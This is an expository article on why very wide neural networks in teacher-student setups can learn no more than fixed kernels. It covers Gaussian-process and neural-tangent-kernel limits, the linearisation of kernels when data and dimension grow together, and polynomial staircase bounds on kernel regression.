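# Why very wide neural networks can learn less than narrower ones from a teacher network, and which scalings of width, data and dimension are degenerate

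## Teacher and student networks, kernels, and what "degenerate" means

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, and the width of a layer is the number of units in it. A wider network can represent more functions, but under the usual scaling of the weights it can predict worse than a narrower one after training on the same examples. Researchers study this effect in a controlled experiment where one network, the teacher, labels the data and another, the student, has to reproduce the teacher's labels on new inputs. Theorists also analyse large networks by letting the width, the number of examples and the number of input coordinates all grow. At some growth rates, the network reduces to a much simpler method, such as linear regression.

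### The two-layer network

Most of the theory concerns a network with a single hidden layer. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, write it as

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x / √d), with i running from 1 to k.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the k hidden units has its own weight vector wᵢ. It computes the weighted sum wᵢ·x and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function, to the result. Common choices are the S-shaped tanh and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The readout weights vᵢ combine the k results into one output. The network therefore has k(d + 1) adjustable numbers, or 11,325 for d = 150 and k = 75, the sizes Barbier and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

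The square roots keep the sums from growing with d and k. In most of this theory, the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussian variables and the entries of wᵢ are of order one, so a sum of d products has typical size √d. Dividing by √d makes each hidden unit's input z behave like a standard Gaussian variable. The sum over hidden units likewise grows as √k when its terms have random signs. The standard scaling divides this sum by √k, while mean-field scaling divides it by k and leads to a different limit.

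The student trains on n examples, each an input with its label. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) distinguishes the training error, the misfit on those n examples, from the test error, the misfit on new inputs. When the labels are numbers, both errors are usually the average squared difference between the student's output and the label. Only the test error shows whether the student has learned the teacher's function, because a large enough network can fit the n examples and still be wrong on other inputs.

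### Ridge regression and kernel regression

The natural yardstick for a network is a method that does not adapt any hidden units. Linear regression predicts w·x, and ridge regression picks the weight vector w that minimises

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and the penalty λ discourages large weights. If X is the n × d table of inputs and y the list of labels, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. There is no search and no risk of getting stuck, but the prediction can only be a linear function of the input.

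Kernel regression lifts that restriction by replacing x with a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, and doing ridge regression on the features. The prediction depends on the features only through their inner products K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The function K is called the kernel and measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction at a new input is a sum of its similarities to the n training inputs, weighted by a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the n × n matrix of similarities among the training inputs. For example, the kernel (x·x′)² gives regression on all d² products of two coordinates, but evaluating it takes only one inner product.

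A kernel is fixed if it is set before the labels are seen and does not change in training. A network whose hidden weights stay frozen at random values has a fixed kernel. Its features are the k hidden outputs, and training the readout weights is ridge regression on them. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, contrasts this with a fully trained network in terms of basis functions. A linear model learns only the coefficients of functions chosen in advance, whereas a fully trained network learns the functions too. Feature learning is a label-driven change in the hidden units that alters which inputs the network treats as similar. The frozen network lacks it, and so does a Bayesian network in the Gaussian-process limit, where the width goes to infinity at fixed data and the network predicts exactly as kernel regression does.

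### The teacher-student experiment

These methods are hard to compare on real data because nobody knows the true function behind, for example, a collection of labelled photographs, or how well the best possible method would do on it. The teacher-student experiment removes both unknowns. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, credit Gardner and Derrida's 1989 work on the perceptron, a network without a hidden layer, with showing the experiment's importance.

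The general recipe, as Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, define it, has two steps. The teacher's weights come from a probability distribution, and the teacher then computes labels, with or without added noise. The student receives the data and some information about the distributions behind them, but never the weights. In the matched setting the student has the teacher's architecture and knows the distribution of its weights and of the noise. ("Knows" is the field's shorthand: the learning procedure may use these facts.)

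For the matched setting the best possible procedure is explicit. Bayes' rule combines the known distribution of the weights with the data into a posterior distribution, which favours the weight settings that account well for the labels. Each setting W gives a prediction f_W(x) at a new input. Write f₀ for the teacher's function and a for the student's guess. Then

average of (f₀(x) − a)² given the data = posterior variance of f_W(x) + (a − posterior mean)².

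So the best guess is the posterior mean, and the remaining error is the posterior variance. Averaged over inputs, teachers and data sets, this is the Bayes-optimal error. *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) stresses that no learning algorithm can do better from the same data. The argument works because, given the data, the teacher's true weights are distributed like a random draw from the posterior. A student that used one such draw instead of the mean would have exactly twice the error, because the teacher and the draw vary independently around the same mean.

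Barbier and colleagues measure error against noisy test labels, while Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, measure it against the teacher's noise-free output. With additive noise, the two errors differ by the variance of the noise.

The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest error achievable from the available information, regardless of computing time. Cui and colleagues point out that evaluating it directly is hard because it requires sampling from a distribution over a number of weights of order d². Theorists therefore rely on formulas for the limit of large sizes, some proved and others obtained by the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. A student that learns by gradient descent, adjusting its weights step by step to lower the training error, may not reach the Bayes-optimal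 error, for reasons unrelated to width.

The inputs have no structure and the target is a random network, a setup that Cui and colleagues concede looks far from practice. They argue that a plausible theory of deep learning should at least be able to answer such questions in this simple case. That seems fair, as long as errors computed for a random teacher are not used to predict errors on photographs.

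### Linear, quadratic and higher parts

Because each hidden unit receives a Gaussian number z, there is a natural way to split what it computes. The Hermite polynomials begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, and for Gaussian z any two of them are uncorrelated. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, expand the activation function as

σ(z) = Σ (μₘ / m!) Heₘ(z), with μₘ = average of σ(z)·Heₘ(z),

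where Heₘ is the polynomial of degree m. The term with m = 1 is the linear part, the term with m = 2 the quadratic part, and everything above is the higher part.

The linear part of this expansion can differ from the linear term of a polynomial. For example, z³ has no linear term as a polynomial, but it increases with z, and its expansion is z³ = 3z + (z³ − 3z). The variance of z³ is 15, of which the linear part 3z accounts for 9 and the remainder for 6, so a straight line captures 60 percent of the variance. The square, z² = 1 + (z² − 1), has no linear part, so its best straight-line fit is flat. For ReLU, the linear, quadratic and higher parts account for about 73, 23 and 3 percent of the variance.

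The choice of activation function thus helps determine what there is to learn. Nguyen and Barbier assume that the function has no quadratic part, which is true of tanh and every other odd function. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) studies the opposite case, a teacher whose hidden units compute z² − 1.

Summing over hidden units gives the same split for the whole network. The linear component depends on the weights only through the vector Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, the quadratic component only through the symmetric d × d matrix Σᵢ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, and the cubic component only through a d × d × d array built the same way. For d = 100, these have 100, 5,050 and 171,700 independent entries. A teacher with 50 hidden units has only 5,050 weights, and these determine every array. A learner that finds the hidden units therefore gets all the components at once, while one that estimates the components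 entry by entry has many more numbers to estimate at each higher degree.

The test error also splits into a sum over degrees. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the term of degree m is μₘ²/m! times a measure of how far student and teacher differ at that degree, so one can ask separately whether a student has learned the teacher's linear part, its quadratic part and the rest.

### Why "width goes to infinity" is incomplete

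An infinite network is easier to analyse than a large finite one because many random fluctuations average out. But a network has several sizes, and the answer can depend on the order in which they grow. Hanin illustrates this with an example that has no hidden layer. It uses ridge regression to learn a linear teacher from a million examples, each with three million input coordinates.

In the noise-free version with a vanishing penalty, ridge regression recovers the teacher's weight vector only along the directions that the examples span. These are one third of all directions, so the test error is two thirds of the variance of the labels. If n goes to infinity first, with d fixed, the examples span every direction and the error is zero. If d goes to infinity first, with n fixed, they span a negligible share and the error is the whole variance. Neither limit resembles the original problem,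 but letting n and d grow together with n/d held at one third gives the correct error.

A hidden layer adds a third size, its width, so Cui treats the growth of the width relative to d and n as part of the definition of a model. Nguyen and Barbier distinguish a width that stays fixed as d grows, a width proportional to d (extensive width), and a width much larger than d. The sample size n may grow in proportion to d or to d². At extensive width, the number of weights also grows in proportion to d².

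The sizes of a single finite network do not determine which limit describes it. If k = 75, d = 150 and n = 22,500, then k is half of d, n is 150 times d, and n equals d². The theorist chooses which of these ratios to hold constant as the sizes grow, and the choice is good if the resulting limit predicts the finite network's errors.

### Degenerate scalings and the two comparisons

A joint growth of k, n and d is a degenerate scaling if the network's advantage over fixed-kernel and linear models shrinks to zero in the limit, or if the network never had one. The advantage is measured in test error, against the best such model trained on the same data with a well-chosen penalty. Camilli and colleagues use "trivialisation" for the case where a deep network reduces to a linear model. "Degenerate" is broader because it also covers networks that do no better than a fixed nonlinear kernel.

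Here, "fixed" means that the kernel is chosen before the labels are seen. Without this requirement, one could use the kernel K(x, x′) = f₀(x)·f₀(x′), built from the teacher's own function, which would reproduce the teacher from a single noise-free example.

Whether a scaling is degenerate depends on the teacher, the learner and the output scaling, as well as on how fast width, data and dimension grow. Degeneracy does not always hurt performance. If the teacher is linear with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, for example, ridge regression is already Bayes-optimal, so every scaling is degenerate.

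The word "width" is ambiguous because the teacher and the student each have one. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two widths as separate parameters, each proportional to d. Below, k₀ is the teacher's width and k is the student's.

In the fixed-teacher comparison, k₀ is fixed while k grows. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a mismatch, in which a student with 200 hidden units learns from a teacher with three. The target, the data and the Bayes-optimal error are the same for every student, so if the test error rises with k, the cause is the student's width or how training works at that width. A Bayesian student with k larger than k₀ is also outside the matched setting, because it averages over networks of the wrong width. Its average error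 can equal the Bayes-optimal error but never fall below it.

In the joint-widening comparison, k₀ and k grow together, so the task changes with width. The function to learn is different, the teacher has more weights, and the Bayes-optimal error changes too. Cui and colleagues note that with a finite number of samples, a very wide target amounts to a Gaussian process, a random function with a known kernel, and a very wide learner amounts to kernel regression. When both are very wide, kernel regression may therefore be the right method.

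Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test error is 0.10 at width 10 and 0.30 at width 1,000. If the teacher is fixed, the narrow student was the better choice. If the teacher widens with the student, the Bayes-optimal error at width 1,000 might also be 0.30, in which case no student of any width could have done better. We can tell whether width has hurt by measuring how far the test error lies above the Bayes-optimal error for the same teacher and amount of data.

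## How infinite width fixes the hidden units

Under standard scaling, each hidden unit of a very wide student contributes so little to the output that fitting the training examples barely changes it. The student then predicts as kernel regression does. This result holds for both Bayesian students and students trained by gradient descent, but with different kernels.

### The network before it sees any labels

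Hidden unit i receives the number zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x/√d, and the output f(x) is the sum of the k terms vᵢσ(zᵢ(x)), divided by √k. All the weights are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. For a Bayesian student, this is the prior, the distribution over networks before any data arrive. At a given input, the k terms are independent because each hidden unit has its own weights, and they average to zero because vᵢ is as often negative as positive. By the central limit theorem, f(x) therefore approaches a Gaussian variable as k grows, provided that each term has finite variance. In this limit, the outputs at any finite list of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal first proved this result for two-layer networks in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996).

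A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one other ingredient, the covariance between its values at two inputs. When we multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average, the products of different hidden units vanish, because vᵢvⱼ averages to zero. The k remaining products have equal averages, and the factor 1/k cancels their number. This leaves

K(x, x′) = average of σ(z)·σ(z′),

where z and z′ are Gaussian with variances ‖x‖²/d and ‖x′‖²/d and covariance x·x′/d. Neither k nor the labels appear. Once we have chosen the Gaussian prior, the activation function alone sets the kernel.

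When d is large, standard Gaussian inputs have squared length close to d. For inputs with squared length exactly d, the kernel depends only on ρ = x·x′/d, the cosine of the angle θ between them. The Hermite expansion then gives K = Σ (μₘ²/m!)·ρᵐ, so the degree-m term of the activation function contributes the ρᵐ term of the kernel. For ReLU the sum is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π, which equals 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. *Computing with Infinite Networks* (Williams, 1997) gives the corresponding formulas for sigmoidal (S-shaped) and Gaussian units.

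If the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance λ, the posterior of a Gaussian process can be computed exactly. Its mean is Σⱼ aⱼK(x, xⱼ) with a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, which is the kernel regression formula with the noise variance as its penalty.

For deeper networks, we repeat the calculation at each layer. Given the outputs of one hidden layer, the inputs to the next are Gaussian, with a covariance that is an average over the earlier layer's units. As that layer widens, the average converges to a fixed value, which we put into the same formula to get the next kernel. With ReLU units, and kernels rescaled so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, two perpendicular inputs have similarity 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.49 after two. Adding layers changes the kernel in the same way whatever the labels are.

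The Gaussian-process limit depends on the readout weights having a finite-variance prior, as well as on large width. If the prior is heavy-tailed with infinite variance, a few very large terms can dominate the sum over hidden units, however many units there are. Neal (2022) points out in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* that individual output weights then do not vanish as the width grows.

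### Why the posterior over hidden weights returns to the prior

The central limit theorem describes the network's output but does not show directly what happens to the hidden weights. A different proof, by Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, is more useful here. Hold the hidden weights W at some values and let only the readout weights vary. The output is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

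K_W(x, x′) = (1/k) · Σᵢ σ(zᵢ(x))·σ(zᵢ(x′)).

A finite network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each W. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that the mixture is itself a Gaussian process only if K_W is the same for almost every W. Otherwise, mixing wide and narrow Gaussians gives a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian has. For a ReLU network at one input, the average of f⁴ is (3 + 15/k) times the squared variance, while for a Gaussian it is exactly 3 times.

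K_W is an average over k independent units, so its random variation shrinks as k grows. For a ReLU network at a single input of squared length d, K_W has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12/√k. The standard deviation is 22 percent of the mean at k = 100 and 2.2 percent at k = 10,000.

The labels can favour one W over another only through K_W, because the probability of the labels given W is a Gaussian density with covariance K_W + λI. Bayes' rule reads

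posterior density of W = prior density of W × p(y | W) / p(y).

If K_W is nearly the same for almost every W, then p(y | W) is too, and the ratio is close to one. The posterior over the hidden weights is therefore nearly the same as the prior.

We can also see how much the data favour a single hidden unit. Let sᵢ be the list of its n outputs on the training inputs. To leading order, the data multiply the prior density of wᵢ by the exponential of

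(1/2k) · [(a·sᵢ)² − sᵢᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹sᵢ − c],

where c is a constant that makes the bracket average to zero. The term (a·sᵢ)² is large for units whose outputs line up with the labels, so this is where feature learning would begin. The factor 1/k in front removes it in the limit.

For example, suppose there is one training example, with label 2 and noise variance 0.1. Under the ReLU prior, this label is 2.6 standard deviations from zero. A hidden unit that receives z = 2 at this input would help explain it, but observing the label makes such a unit only 1.7 percent more probable at k = 1,000, and 0.17 percent more probable at k = 10,000.

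Given the hidden weights, the posterior mean of each readout weight vᵢ is (a·sᵢ)/√k, which also shrinks to zero as k grows. But these means add (a·sᵢ)σ(zᵢ(x))/k per unit to the output, and the k contributions sum to Σⱼ aⱼK_W(x, xⱼ), which stays of order one. In the limit, the labels affect the prediction only through the readout weights, which are fit by ridge regression on random features.

Pleiss and Cunningham use the same decomposition to define "feature learning" precisely in a Bayesian network. At finite width, the posterior mean is an average of kernel regressions with different kernels K_W, and the labels determine how much weight each kernel gets. At infinite width, the average contains only one kernel, which does not depend on the labels.

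### Gradient descent and the neural tangent kernel

Most networks learn by gradient descent rather than by Bayes' rule, and under gradient descent the hidden weights do move. Start from random Gaussian weights, write rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ for the current error on example j, and reduce the training loss ½Σrⱼ² in very small steps. With σ′ for the derivative of σ, the weights change at the rates

dvᵢ/dt = −(1/√k) · Σⱼ rⱼ σ(zᵢ(xⱼ)),

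dwᵢ/dt = −(1/√k) · Σⱼ rⱼ vᵢ σ′(zᵢ(xⱼ)) xⱼ/√d.

Both have a factor 1/√k, which comes from the output scaling. The input zᵢ(x) to a hidden unit therefore moves by about 1/√k over the whole of training. Its typical size is one, so it moves by about 10 percent at k = 100, 1 percent at k = 10,000 and 0.1 percent at k = 1,000,000, up to a factor that depends on the data.

The network's output still changes by order one. A change in zᵢ is multiplied by another factor of 1/√k before it reaches the output, so each of the k units contributes about 1/k. These contributions add up because gradient descent gives them all the same sign. To raise the network's output, for example, it increases the output of units with positive readout weights and decreases the output of units with negative ones.

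Suppose a ReLU network is trained on one input with squared length d and label 1, and its initial output is 0. At k = 10,000, training changes zᵢ by about vᵢ/100 in the half of the units that are active and leaves it unchanged in the rest. It changes each readout weight by about σ(zᵢ)/100. The changes in the hidden weights and the changes in the readout weights each raise the output by 0.5.

To find the kernel, combine the two rates into a rate for the output at any input x:

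df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ) rⱼ,

Θ(x, x′) = (1/k) · Σᵢ σ(zᵢ(x))σ(zᵢ(x′)) + (x·x′/d) · (1/k) · Σᵢ vᵢ² σ′(zᵢ(x))σ′(zᵢ(x′)).

The first part comes from training the readout weights and the second from training the hidden weights. This equation is exact at any width, but at finite width Θ changes during training. As k grows, two things happen. The averages over units lose their dependence on the random starting weights, and a movement of 1/√k per unit becomes too small to change them. Θ then tends to the fixed function

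Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + (x·x′/d) · average of σ′(z)σ′(z′),

which is the neural tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018. With Θ fixed, the equation for the output is linear and has an explicit solution. After long training, and averaged over random starting weights, the prediction is Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y, where Θ(x, X) lists the similarities of x to the training inputs and Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the n × n matrix of similarities among them. This is kernel regression with a vanishing penalty.

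*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the same limit in terms of the weights. It replaces the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. For learning rates below a threshold, the paper proves that gradient descent on a network of width k stays within a distance of order 1/√k of gradient descent on this linear model. It also reports an experiment in which ReLU networks with three hidden layers were trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as 1/√k in the first and last layers and as 1/k in the layers between. Each unit in those middle layers has k incoming weights, so relative changes of order 1/k can still shift its input by order 1/√k if they are coordinated.

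The first and last layers move by similarly small relative amounts, and in the one-example case the hidden weights account for half of the fit. The network doesn't learn features because these movements are too small to change which inputs it treats as similar. These measurements help to correct a common description of the limit, given in the essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

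The tangent kernel generally differs from the Bayesian kernel K. For inputs of squared length d, it is Σ (m + 1)(μₘ²/m!)·ρᵐ, so its degree-m term is m + 1 times that of K. Lee and colleagues show that if training changes only the readout weights, the tangent kernel equals K and the average prediction equals the Bayesian posterior mean. When all the weights train, the predictions across random initializations still form a Gaussian process, but it is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

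### What stays fixed while the width grows

Both arguments hold n and d fixed while k goes to infinity. The central limit theorem is applied to a fixed, finite list of inputs, and the law of large numbers only to the n² entries of one kernel matrix. If n grows too, these arguments can fail. With k = 10,000 and n = 20,000, for example, the matrix K_W has rank at most 10,000, so it assigns zero variance to at least half of all directions. The limiting matrix K usually has no such directions, so K_W cannot be close to it in every direction. Similarly, (a·sᵢ)² is the square of a sum over n examples, and if it grows in proportion to k, the factor 1/k no longer shrinks it to zero.

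For a fixed list of inputs, the sum over hidden units becomes Gaussian as the width grows, whatever the input dimension d is. But learning a function of many coordinates takes many examples, so a theory that holds the number of examples n fixed leaves out most of the interesting cases when d is large.

Neither derivation involves the teacher. In the fixed-teacher comparison, an infinitely wide student does kernel regression even if the teacher has only three hidden units, and the kernel does not depend on those units. In the joint-widening comparison with Gaussian weights, the teacher also becomes a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel K, so regression with K is Bayes-optimal when the penalty equals the noise variance. Adapting the hidden units could then not improve any method beyond this regression at fixed n.

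### The objections of Neal and MacKay, and deep Gaussian processes

The infinite limit appealed to Bayesians in the 1990s because it avoided the need to choose a network's size. Williams wrote that basing this choice on the amount of data makes little sense to a Bayesian, whose model should reflect an understanding of the problem. The Gaussian-process formula also made an infinite network's predictions computable. But Neal, in a passage that Pleiss and Cunningham quote, called the limit "disappointing" because infinite networks "do not have hidden units that represent 'hidden features'". Many people regarded such features as the interesting part of neural network learning. In 1998 the physicist David MacKay asked how Gaussian processes could possibly replace neural networks, and whether researchers had discarded something valuable.

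This question is hard to settle with ordinary networks because widening them has two effects. Extra units let the network represent more functions, but they also bring it closer to a fixed kernel, which reduces its ability to adapt. Pleiss and Cunningham separate the two effects by studying deep Gaussian processes, in which each unit is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process and takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. With a suitable kernel, a single unit can already approximate any continuous function. Extra width therefore adds no capacity, so any effect it has must have another cause.

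Such a stack nevertheless converges to a single Gaussian process with a fixed kernel if the widths of its inner layers go to infinity one after another. This theorem covers all the usual kernels, provided that they scale suitably with the number of units they take as input.

The main example has two layers. The first layer has H units, each drawn with kernel k₁(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2d). The second layer applies the kernel exp(−‖f₁(x) − f₁(x′)‖²/2H) to the first layer's outputs. For each first-layer unit, the difference between its outputs at x and x′ is Gaussian with variance 2(1 − k₁). The squared distance divided by H is the average of H such squared differences, so as H grows it tends to 2(1 − k₁), and the second layer's kernel tends to exp(k₁ − 1). The first layer is still random, but its randomness no longer affects how similar two inputs are under the second layer's kernel.

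Two inputs with k₁ = 0.5 always have a similarity of 0.61 in the infinite-width limit. At width one, their similarity is exp(−u²/2), where u is a standard Gaussian variable, so it is 1 if u = 0 and 0.14 if u = 2. The posterior can weight these values according to the labels.

Pleiss and Cunningham fitted this model to noisy data from a step function, which is flat on both sides of a jump at zero. At width one, the posterior kernel was high even for distant inputs away from the jump, but only for close inputs near it, and the model fitted the jump. The limiting kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so it cannot vary with location in this way. The fit became worse as the width increased.

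This is good evidence for Neal's complaint, since the wide model loses adaptability without gaining capacity. Fixed kernels are not always inferior, though. Pleiss and Cunningham also prove that a deep Gaussian process built from layers of this distance-based kind cannot have negative prior correlations between its outputs. A single Gaussian process can, so a well-chosen fixed kernel can express prior knowledge that two outputs tend to have opposite signs.

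An ordinary neural network lies between the two cases. Each hidden unit supplies only one function, σ(zᵢ), so a very narrow network may be unable to represent the target. Widening it at first adds capacity that it needs. This is consistent with Pleiss and Cunningham's experiments, in which the best width was larger for Bayesian neural networks than for deep Gaussian processes, but still finite.

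## What a fixed kernel can learn in high dimension

The kernel of a very wide network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Rotating all the inputs together leaves its values unchanged, so it cannot favour the directions that matter to the target. It has to learn all the polynomial terms of a given degree at once, and in high dimension there are a great many of them.

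### The number of terms at each degree

With d = 100, there are 100 linear terms, 5,050 quadratic terms, 171,700 cubic terms and more than 4.4 million terms of degree four. In general, there are about dᵐ/m! terms of degree m.

The kernel K = Σ (μₘ²/m!)·ρᵐ, with ρ = x·x′/d, contains all of them. Multiplying out ρᵐ produces every product of m coordinates, each with the same factor 1/dᵐ. The kernel therefore splits its degree-m weight, μₘ²/m!, evenly among about dᵐ/m! functions, so each has an eigenvalue of about μₘ²/dᵐ. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn functions with larger eigenvalues. At d = 100, each step up in degree divides the eigenvalue by about 100, apart from the change in μₘ².

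The sample size also sets a hard limit. A kernel predictor Σⱼ aⱼK(x, xⱼ) combines n functions, and the training inputs determine these functions without any reference to the labels. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the target has only degree-m terms. Neither the inputs nor the kernel prefers any direction, so on average the n functions capture at most a fraction n/B of the target's variance, where B is the number of independent functions of degree m. This is true even if we choose the coefficients aⱼ with full knowledge of the target. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, a kernel can capture only about 6 percent of a purely cubic target. (On the sphere, B is 5,049 for degree two and 171,600 for degree three, slightly below the counts above, because the squares of the coordinates add up to a constant.)

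The limit applies even to a target as simple as x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on a single coordinate. If that coordinate were known in advance, a handful of examples would be enough to fit the function.

### When n and d grow in proportion, the kernel becomes linear

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved an early result of this kind. It concerns the n × n matrix with entries f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where f is a smooth function and n and d grow in proportion. In the simplest case, the coordinates of the inputs are independent, with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments. The matrix then approaches

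c·11ᵀ + f′(0)·XXᵀ/d + v·I, with c = f(0) + f″(0)/2d and v = f(1) − f(0) − f′(0),

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. All eigenvalues of the difference tend to zero. The middle term is the kernel of linear regression, the first acts much like an intercept, and the multiple of the identity has the same effect as a larger ridge penalty. The kernel exp(x·x′/d), for example, contains every degree, and has f(0) = f′(0) = 1 and v = e − 2 ≈ 0.72. On the training inputs, using it with penalty λ amounts in the limit to using a linear kernel with an intercept and penalty λ + 0.72.

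The reason is that independent inputs in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so xᵢ·xⱼ/d is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. In the Taylor expansion of exp(0.1), the linear term is 0.1, the quadratic term 0.005 and the cubic term less than 0.0002. Each off-diagonal entry is therefore nearly linear, but small errors could add up across the matrix's n² entries. El Karoui showed that the quadratic terms do add up, but only to a constant matrix, and that the cubic terms vanish. On the diagonal, xᵢ·xᵢ/d is close to 1, so every degree contributes in full, which produces v·I.

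El Karoui found this surprising because people use kernels to make linear methods nonlinear. The theorem describes the kernel matrix, not the test error, and covers only sample sizes proportional to d.

### The staircase

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) determined the test error for sample sizes that grow as any power of d. The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, and the target can be any function with finite variance.

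Their lower bound applies when n is smaller than dᵐ⁺¹ by a factor of at least a small power of d. In that case, no predictor of the form Σⱼ aⱼK(x, xⱼ) has a limiting test error below the variance of the target's part above degree m. The bound covers every rotation-invariant kernel, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights, so adding layers does not get a network in the kernel limit below this error.

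A second theorem shows that kernel ridge regression attains this bound when n is much larger than dᵐ log d and the kernel gives positive weight to every degree up to m. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows. At each step, the regression fully learns the part of the target of the next degree, but nothing of higher degrees.

The table gives the limiting error for a teacher with one hidden unit, as a percentage of the variance of the teacher's noise-free output. The student is ridge regression with a kernel that contains every polynomial degree.

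| Sample size | Range at d = 100 | ReLU teacher | z³ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| between d and d² | 100 to 10,000 | 27% | 40% |
| between d² and d³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 3% | 40% |
| between d³ and d⁴ | 1,000,000 to 100,000,000 | 3% | 0% |

A ReLU unit has no cubic part, so its error does not fall when the sample size reaches about d³. At finite d, the error falls gradually at each step, and the percentages apply to sample sizes well inside each range.

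Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with a result of Mei, Bai and Montanari on a student with one hidden unit. Under technical conditions on the activation function, gradient descent on this student reaches an error of order (d log d)/n once n exceeds a multiple of d log d. This is the most extreme case of the fixed-teacher comparison, because a student of width one beats a student of infinite width whenever n is well above d log d and the kernel still misses part of the target. In the joint-widening comparison, the staircase need not be a disadvantage, because no method can learn the higher-degree terms where regression with K is Bayes-optimal.

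The second theorem holds for every penalty below a threshold, even one so close to zero that the predictor fits the noisy training labels almost exactly. As with El Karoui's v·I, the polynomial degrees that n samples are too few to resolve add roughly a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, which acts as a ridge penalty.

The theorems are asymptotic, but Ghorbani and colleagues saw the same failures in simulations of moderate size. They trained only the readout weights of networks with shifted ReLU units. The target added the squares of half the coordinates and subtracted the squares of the other half, so it had no linear part. At d = 20, 30, 50 and 100, these networks did no better than a constant prediction. The tangent model, the part of the network's first-order expansion that comes from moving the hidden weights, learned this target but failed on the cubic target Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ)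 at d = 30 and d = 50. These students had finite width, which limits the degree they can fit much as sample size does.

The frozen networks failed because their hidden units pointed in random directions, not because the cubic target is hard for a network to represent. When Ghorbani and colleagues used their knowledge of the target to point each hidden weight vector along a coordinate axis, fitting only the readout weights gave an error well below that of a constant prediction.

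### A single ReLU unit at high accuracy

The staircase concerns kernels that treat all directions alike, so it does not settle whether other frozen features would do better. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a limit for almost any features whose distribution is fixed before the target is known.

The argument begins with a linear target w·x, where w has length one, and k random linear features. If k is at most half the input dimension d, the squared error is at least 1/4 with probability close to one, whatever readout weights we choose. The features span a random subspace of dimension at most d/2, so a large part of w almost certainly lies outside it.

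In the main theorem, the target is a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x + b), with standard Gaussian inputs, a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. The student is a weighted sum Σ uᵢfᵢ(x) of k features. If its squared error is at most 1/50, then

k · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of their coefficients must therefore grow exponentially with d. If the features start with a random linear map, as in a randomly initialised network, the bound holds for every w of this length. For arbitrary features, including those of a kernel, it holds for at least one w.

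The proof adds about 6d² ReLU units with the same weight vector but different biases to form a wave along one direction. The squared correlation between a wave along a random direction and any function chosen beforehand is, on average, exponentially small in d. A modest number of frozen features with modest coefficients therefore cannot approximate the wave. If they could approximate every ReLU unit in the sum, they could also approximate the wave, so they must fail on at least one unit.

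Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the restriction on the coefficients was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) removed it in *Approximate is Good Enough*, showing that the number of features must itself be exponential. Their bound is for squared error. They point out that proving an equally strong bound on classification error by the same technique would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

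Frozen features are very inefficient for this target, but their requirements are exponential only if the permitted error, relative to the target's size, shrinks as d grows. With a weight vector of length d³, the unit's input varies on a scale of d³, which is a million for d = 100, while the permitted squared error is 1/50. Dividing the target by d³, so that its weight vector has length one, reduces the permitted squared error to 1/(50d⁶). For a fixed percentage error, the staircase gives much milder requirements. For a ReLU unit with no bias, a suitable kernel's squared error falls to about 3 percent of the unit's variance once n is well above d².

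### Inputs that vary most along the relevant directions

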